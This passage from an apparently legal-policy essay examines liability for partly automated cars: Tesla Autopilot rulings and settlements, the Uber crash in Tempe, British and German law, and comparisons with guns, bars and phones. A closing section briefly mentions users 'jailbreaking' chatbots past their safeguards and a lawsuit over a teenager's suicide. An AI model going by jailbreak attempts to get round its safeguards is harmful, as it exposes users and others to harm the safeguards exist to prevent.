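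The appeals court reversed that ruling. Kuntz (2025) explained in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct bad enough to support a manslaughter conviction. He found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art," that it met every industry and regulatory standard, and that Tesla had warned drivers repeatedly. The decision did not affect the estate's claim for ordinary compensation.

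Bloom declined to follow it. She said *Banner* had come at an earlier stage with a thinner record, and that the plaintiffs before her had shown that Tesla knew of the danger and that other carmakers had avoided it. But the two cases differ less than that suggests, since the Banner estate also relied on federal investigators' warnings and on the missing camera. Federal judges applying Florida law normally have to follow Florida's appeals courts, so the punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict.

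In July 2026 the NTSB found that the driver of the Tesla that hit a house in Texas had overridden Autopilot by flooring the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee, by contrast, had pressed his accelerator less than a fifth of the way, and his car was still steering itself. A driver who floors the pedal has taken over, perhaps by mistake, so the case for blaming the designer has to rest on something other than the driver's inattention.

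### Settlements and the name "Autopilot"

Most of these suits never reach a jury. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang just before trial in 2024. In 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). In September it settled, on secret terms, the case of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California interstate at about 70 miles an hour. Families get paid sooner and more certainly when they settle, but other plaintiffs and carmakers learn nothing about which designs a jury would accept.

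The Mendoza suit threatened Tesla because the family said the driver himself had believed Tesla's advertising and thought the car would drive itself, a reason that didn't apply in Florida. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading." He also ruled that the family could sue over Elon Musk's statements, including his claim that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. So a court won't necessarily treat such claims as puffery.

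Plaintiffs still have to connect the advertising to a particular person. McGee testified that Musk's statements hadn't affected his decision to buy the car. In a separate suit by buyers who say Tesla's "self-driving" claims deceived them, the company has asked a federal appeals court to decertify the class, arguing that there is no proof every buyer saw the statement at issue (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

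A regulator can act against a misleading name without finding anyone who was misled. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of exaggerating what its systems could do, and an administrative judge ruled against the company in December 2025. The department was ready to impose a 30-day suspension of Tesla's license to sell cars. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that the department dropped the suspension in February, after Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in the state and made clearer when Full Self-Driving needs supervision. The remedy came years after most of the crashes, and it doesn't address drivers who stop paying attention because the system works well.

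A 2026 Florida bill by Senator Tom Leek would have moved the other way, limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowing punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March, though Leek can file it again.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Juries in civil cases can divide blame by percentages, but prosecutors can only decide whether to charge a person or company. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and step in, and investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

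The NTSB also found many faults at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change erased its record of where she was heading. Uber had the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever the computer was driving. It had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of probation.

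That outcome closely fits Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez failed at her job in a way anyone can understand. But the job was to watch a machine that seldom needs help, which people do badly, and Uber had removed both the colleague and the braking system that might have made up for her lapse. Prosecutors would have found it hard to prove which of Uber's decisions was a crime and who made it.

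Drivers of privately owned cars are in the same position. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and also got probation.

### How people divide blame when both fail

In 2020 Edmond Awad and his colleagues published experiments on how people assign blame when a human and a machine share the driving. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could take over. Each role could go to a person or a machine, which made four kinds of car.

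In stories where only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In one such story, the primary driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver took control and steered into the pedestrian.

In other stories, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. When a human and a machine shared the car, participants now blamed the machine less, whichever was driving. Awad and his colleagues concluded that juries might let makers off too lightly, and that federal regulators should therefore set safety standards for these cars.

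Participants in a 2022 study by Niek Beckers and his colleagues also put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognized that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash.

These results conflict with the experiment that Robertson describes, in which participants blamed the automation more than a driver who made a mistake while taking over. The wording of the stories may explain some of the difference, because a driver who tries to respond to the car's request and fails is more sympathetic than one who does nothing.

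The *Benavides* jury gave two-thirds of the blame to the driver, McGee, which is the direction Awad's experiments would predict. An unbiased jury might have done the same, since McGee was speeding, on the phone and ignoring warnings. Jurors also hear weeks of testimony about what a company knew, while people in the experiments read a short story. When the evidence includes 23 strikeouts and a rival's working safeguard, a jury may blame the maker much more than people in an experiment do.

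### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

A legislature can decide in advance who is responsible for the driving, which avoids disputes about what a particular driver believed. Some American states have done this for cars that drive themselves. Florida, for instance, treats an automated driving system as the car's operator while it is on. But that rule doesn't cover partial automation, so it didn't apply to McGee.

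Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in the same way, but in more detail. The government will authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a human watching. The target is for these cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must answer to the regulator for how each authorized car drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge," is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. That person must still be fit to drive and must take over if the car signals them to, once they have had enough time to do so.

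Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, including an injured user. The victims don't have to prove a defect first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The insurer can refuse to pay a user who skipped a safety-critical software update, so some of the burden of safe use stays with the owner.

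This arrangement protects people who read a book in a car that the government has approved for that use. It does not protect someone in McGee's position, because a driver using partial automation remains legally responsible for everything the car does. But the Act makes it a crime to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which would cover some of the advertising that Robertson criticized. The government aims to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

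Germany starts from a different rule, one much older than automation. Under its road traffic act, the keeper of a car, usually the owner, must compensate people whom the car injures even if nobody drove badly, and compulsory insurance covers the cost. The driver is also liable unless he can show that he wasn't at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't need to know whether the human or the software made the mistake. The law caps this no-fault liability at €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries, but parliament doubled the cap to €10 million for cars that were driving themselves.

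Germany's 2017 law also lets the driver of a Level 3 car turn away from the road while the system drives. The driver must stay alert enough to take over at once if the system signals for it, or if it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The second condition is hard on drivers, because someone who is allowed to look away may miss obvious signs of trouble. The law also requires these cars to record when control passes between the human and the system. Such records would have helped in Florida, where the plaintiffs spent years fighting over crash data. Electrek reports that Bloom penalized Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs didn't exist.

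A pedestrian's claim against a German keeper puts no pressure on the carmaker unless the insurer goes after it. For that, the insurer has to show that the car was defective, and the European Union has just made this easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write it into its own law. It makes several changes that matter for automated driving:

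- Software counts as a product, and a maker can be liable for a defect that it introduces in an update or fails to fix with one.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If a case is so technical that the injured person would have great difficulty proving a defect or its effect, and the claim is likely to be right, the court presumes what is missing and the company has to disprove it.

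Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Tesla's warnings would therefore have carried less weight in Europe than they did with the Florida court in *Banner*.

The directive keeps a rule from its 1985 predecessor that would have changed the Key Largo case more than any of its new rules. If a defect and a third person's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim the whole loss and has to recover the other person's share itself. A court that found Autopilot defective would have ordered Tesla to pay Benavides's family and Angulo all of their compensation instead of a third of it. If McGee had been the one injured, the court could have reduced or refused his compensation because of his own fault. Tesla's total bill would still almost certainly have been lower, because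 most European courts don't award punitive damages and they award far less for pain and grief than a Miami jury does.

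## How far the gun and alcohol comparisons hold for automated driving

People arguing about Tesla crashes often bring up guns. A writer for Defector complained that asking whether Tesla owners understood Autopilot's risks was like reporting on assault weapons by worrying that a rifle might blow up in its owner's hands. The people a Tesla hits never agreed to those risks. A reader commenting on a New Atlas story about a Tesla crash in Texas used the gun comparison the opposite way, asking why carmakers should accept responsibility when gun makers accept none.

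With the law on bars added, the case for putting more of the burden of safe use on carmakers goes like this:

1. The law requires guns that small children can't fire and bars that refuse drunk customers.
2. It does so because the supplier can predict someone else's carelessness and prevent the harm cheaply.
3. Carmakers can predict that some drivers will stop watching the road, and can cheaply prevent much of the harm.
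4. So the law should require cars that inattentive drivers can't misuse.

Step 1 is weaker than it sounds. Only Massachusetts and a few other states have such rules for handguns, a ten-pound trigger probably doesn't stop the average five-year-old, and a bar in Maryland or California usually isn't liable for a crash caused by an adult customer. Step 4 sets too high a standard, because no camera can make a driver react in time. A weaker conclusion, that carmakers should have to take the precautions that are worth their cost, would still matter.

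A simpler problem with the New Atlas reader's argument is that gun makers are liable for some design defects, and most of their protection comes from statutes that legislatures wrote for that one industry and can repeal. Baker describes a 1983 California law that gave gun makers immunity from suits claiming that a gun's risks outweighed its benefits. The legislature repealed it in 2002, which is partly why Enrique Chavez could later ask a jury to weigh the design of his Glock.

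Whether step 4 follows from the first three, even in this weaker form, depends on how alike the products are.

| | Guns | Alcohol | Partly automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who misuses it | Children and others the owner didn't mean to have it; owners, by mistake; criminals | Mostly adults the bar chose to serve | The licensed driver who bought it, or someone the owner lets drive |
| Who can detect the misuse as it happens | Usually only people in the room | The bartender, but not the brewer | The maker's sensors, if it fitted good ones |
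| Whether the supplier can act after the sale | Only with the owner's cooperation | The bar can refuse the next drink; the brewer can do nothing | Yes, by software update or lockout |
| Whether the product encourages the misuse | Not much, though a pistol with its magazine out can seem empty | Yes, each drink weakens the judgment needed to refuse another | Yes, reliable steering makes it harder to keep watching |
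| Who is hurt | Owners, their families and friends, crime victims | Drinkers and other people on the road | Drivers, passengers and other people on the road |
| What the precaution costs careful users | Some can't fire a gun with a heavy trigger; a grip safety costs them little | Almost nothing | Needless warnings, and no automation on some roads |
| Special legal protection | The 2005 Act, some state laws and perhaps the Second Amendment | Caps on damages and strict rules of proof in many states | No national shield |

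### What a heavy trigger can't do for a car

A heavy trigger works, to the extent that it does, because the people it should stop are consistently weaker than the people it should let through. A car's key does the same job. But an inattentive driver bought the car, has every right to turn the system on, and may have been watching the road properly a minute ago. No check that a carmaker could make only once, at the start of the trip, would distinguish him from a careful driver.

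Other gun parts are a closer comparison because they guard against mistakes by the person holding the gun. A manual safety lever is like an optional setting in a driver-assistance system, since both protect only the people who use them. A loaded-chamber indicator is like a dashboard warning, since it can correct a false belief if the person looks at it. A warning might help a driver who thinks, as George McGee did, that Autopilot will stop for a parked car, but it does much less for one who knows the danger and picks up the phone anyway.

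The best match is the magazine disconnect, which stops a pistol from firing when its magazine is out. Like a geofence that keeps a driving system off unsuitable roads, it has the advantage that the maker doesn't have to judge the user.

Early airbags, like heavy triggers, used the same force for everybody. They suited men of average size and endangered children and lighter adults, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith recalled in a post for Stanford CIS (2018), the university's internet law center. Carmakers first made airbags less powerful and later fitted sensors that keep the airbag from inflating when a small child is in the front seat. Personalized pistols also adapt to their users, but they are expensive. A car with partial automation already has computers, screens and often a camera, so checking on the driver adds little to its price.

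### The bartender and the camera

Serving alcohol is a better comparison for automated driving than a gun's trigger. A bartender and a driver-facing camera can both detect signs that someone is no longer fit to continue, and in both cases the supplier can stop the service. Careful users lose little when that happens, because nobody needs another drink and lane centering has no proven safety benefit. McGee often got around Autopilot's shutdowns, or "strikeouts," by parking for a moment, whereas a bar would be in serious trouble if it threw out a drunk customer and served him again a few minutes later.

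But a bartender decides whether to serve each drink, and he can use his judgment if, for example, he knows that a regular sways because of a bad hip. A carmaker writes one rule for every driver, usually long before the trip, and no employee is watching when the software applies it. So a court has to ask whether the rule was reasonable, which is ordinary design law, rather than what an employee saw. This helps the carmaker because nobody at the company looked at a distracted driver and carried on regardless. It also hurts, because engineers who had years to think about strikeouts have less excuse for a mistake than a bartender on a busy night.

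A carmaker that fits a good driver-monitoring camera can tell which customers are misusing its product. This weakens the argument that a carmaker is like a brewer, which makes the product but isn't present when it is misused. A carmaker that leaves the camera out can't detect misuse, so the bar rule, which bases liability on what the supplier notices, would do harm by itself because it would give carmakers a reason not to fit one. Design-defect law closes that gap by letting a plaintiff argue that the missing camera was the defect.

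Some courts have extended the duty to people who see much less than a bartender. *Analyzing the Oklahoma Supreme Court's Peculiar Expansion of Dram Shop Liability* (Sexton, 2018) describes a 2017 ruling that a shop must not sell low-point beer to clearly drunk adults, even though they will drink it somewhere else. A clerk may see the buyer for only a minute. In *Kubert v. Best* (2013), a teenager had been texting at the wheel when he hit a couple on a motorcycle. A New Jersey appeals court said that someone who sends a text can be liable if they know the recipient is driving and will read it, but it cleared the friend who had texted him because there was too little evidence that she knew. In both states the duty depended on knowing something about a particular person at a particular moment, and a carmaker can design a system to respond to that kind of information.

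However, alcohol impairs the user more than automation does. Someone who has had nine drinks can't sober up on request, so the bar has to refuse to serve him. A driver looking at a phone can look up within a second, and the Tesla drivers in the month-long study nearly always responded before a warning escalated. It is therefore fair for a carmaker to start with a warning, and a driver who ignores it deserves more of the blame than a drunk customer who accepts another drink.

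Automation still changes the person using it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) quotes the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who rejected both "guns kill people" and "people kill people" and wrote, "You are different with a gun in your hand." This applies at least as well to partial automation. Fortune (2025) reported that before the *Benavides* trial, Tesla compared the crash with the many accidents that distracted drivers have caused "since cellphones were invented." But in an ordinary car, a driver who reaches for a dropped phone soon feels the car drift and has a reason to look up. If the car keeps itself in its lane, he may get no such signal until something is in the way.

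### After the sale

Carmakers can keep control over a product after they sell it, in a way that gun and alcohol makers cannot. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla sent Autopilot to its customers overnight as a software update in the fall of 2015, which allowed cars they already owned to steer themselves. A company that can add a feature this way can also limit or remove it.

People noticed this soon after the news of Joshua Brown's death. In *a public beta phase ???*, a July 2016 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant suggested that Tesla find the small group of reckless users and revoke their privileges by software update. The technology writer Brad Templeton discussed the same idea in *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* and pointed out that Tesla knew many customers were treating Autopilot as a real self-driving system.

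Software updates also take effect much faster than a rule for new guns would. Tesla's 2023 recall reached nearly every affected car in about two years, while old guns stay in use for generations. The slow replacement of old guns is a fair objection to childproofing rules, but a similar objection hardly applies to a software fix, except in cars that lack the necessary hardware, such as a camera aimed at the driver.

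Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, argued that sellers' obligations could grow as they gained more information about their products and users and more control over them. He expected this to affect claims such as failure to warn or update after a sale and "negligent enabling" of someone else's wrongdoing. A similar idea underlies the older rule of negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a friend he knows is drunk can be liable for the crash. A carmaker usually knows nothing about a buyer's driving on the day of the sale, but after a string of strikeouts it could know a good deal, and it supplies the system again every time it lets the buyer turn it on. For a driver with McGee's record, this is a better argument than any in the law on triggers.

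A carmaker with usage data can count how often drivers misuse its system. CleanTechnica's *Foreseeable Abuse & Tesla Autopilot* (2021) objected that foreseeable abuse is too messy a standard for courts or regulators, but that problem arises when a company has to imagine what its customers might do. Judges have had trouble with the standard, and In Compliance Magazine quotes one court's reminder that foreseeability does not cover "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination."

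Warning counts can also mislead, because many warnings in the Tesla study went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. A company that banned people for collecting warnings would therefore ban many careful drivers. Strikeouts are a much safer measure. Privacy is a more serious problem, because a car could keep a record of every glance, whereas a bartender forgets most of what he sees. Drivers might reasonably want a camera that sends nothing to the company. The company would then know less about each driver, but the car could still count strikeouts and lock the system.

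### Were the comparisons picked to suit?

The alcohol comparison can support either side on whether carmakers should pay, because bars can be liable for crashes caused by drunk customers, while brewers generally are not. The phone is the hardest comparison for plaintiffs. In *Meador v. Apple* (2018), a Texas driver crashed after looking at a message on her iPhone, killing two people and paralyzing a child. Apple had sought a patent on a way to lock drivers' phones but hadn't put it in the iPhone. A federal appeals court still ruled for Apple, because no Texas case had treated the urge to check a phone as a legal cause of a crash. A California appeals court also ruled for Apple that year, in a case about a driver using FaceTime.

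The drivers in those cases made much the same mistake as McGee, but the products differ, as the table shows. A phone maker can't easily tell a driver from a passenger, so a lockout might inconvenience bus passengers, while a camera above a steering wheel monitors only the driver, whose job is to watch the road. Unlike a phone, an automated driving system also takes over the steering, which makes looking away feel safe.

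Some comparisons fail because the cases differ in ways that matter. Digital Trends likened Tesla's warnings to a restaurant notice that says "eat at your own risk," but a diner who gets food poisoning hasn't misused anything. Smith gave a better reply on Robohub, pointing out that Tesla's reasoning would also excuse a company that sold an outrageously dangerous car with a warning saying so.

### Cars have their own law, and drivers have licenses

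Courts have been deciding car cases for a century, so a lawyer might question the need for comparisons with guns or bars. Smith concluded in later work that existing product liability law, though imperfect, is probably compatible with automated driving. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the common view that robots will seriously challenge negligence and design-defect law. If they are right, judges can decide automated driving cases without either comparison, since *Larsen* already covers a carmaker that knows its customers will crash.

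That is a good reason to keep gun cases out of a trial over a car. But a legislature or agency must decide whether to require a precaution before anyone is hurt, and past rules for bars, triggers and lighters are some of the best evidence of how such requirements turn out. The ABA Journal's *Who's to blame when self-driving cars crash?* gives the basic rule that people can't delegate responsibility for driving to their cars, but that rule doesn't make the driver solely responsible. Drunk drivers are responsible for their driving too, yet in most states the bar that served them may also have to pay damages.

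In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal driver-monitoring standard that offered a similar choice could also protect a carmaker that picked the weakest option. To prevent this, Congress or regulators would need to make clear that juries could still hold carmakers to a higher standard.

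The license is a stronger objection. The state has tested the driver and can punish him or take his license away, none of which is true of a three-year-old with a pistol. This justifies putting more of the loss on the driver than anyone would put on a child, as the *Benavides* jury did. But a driving test doesn't measure how well someone can supervise a machine for two hours. Railways license and train their drivers far more thoroughly, and many still fit vigilance devices, which brake the train if the driver doesn't respond. The participant who wanted Tesla to rescind privileges said the rail industry's experience with these devices had been mostly unhappy, because naive designs don't achieve what their designers want. Train drivers can learn to press a button by habit, as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. So even licensed drivers need monitoring, and a crude monitor isn't enough.

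### Chatbots and AI agents

Chatbot makers have also begun to blame harm on user misuse. After sixteen-year-old Adam Raine killed himself in 2025, his parents sued OpenAI. According to PC Gamer, the company answered that his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. The family's lawyer, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), replied that Adam had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act." In the table's terms, a chatbot company is closer to a carmaker than to a gun maker, because conversations pass through its own computers and it can change the model at any time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer who blames a user for "jailbreaking" a model, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, might have to show that those safeguards were sufficient. Courts have settled little of this. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI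 in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and California's sued in November.

The reasoning applies poorly where misuse is hard to recognize. Eyes off the road look much the same in any driver, but a novelist and a poisoner may ask a chatbot the same question, so a stricter check burdens careful users more. The reasoning applies better to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf while the user is supposed to supervise. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) draw lessons from the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. They warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by making users approve an agent's plan at the last second. They argue that such approval counts as real consent only if the user has had a proper chance to understand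 what the agent is doing and why.
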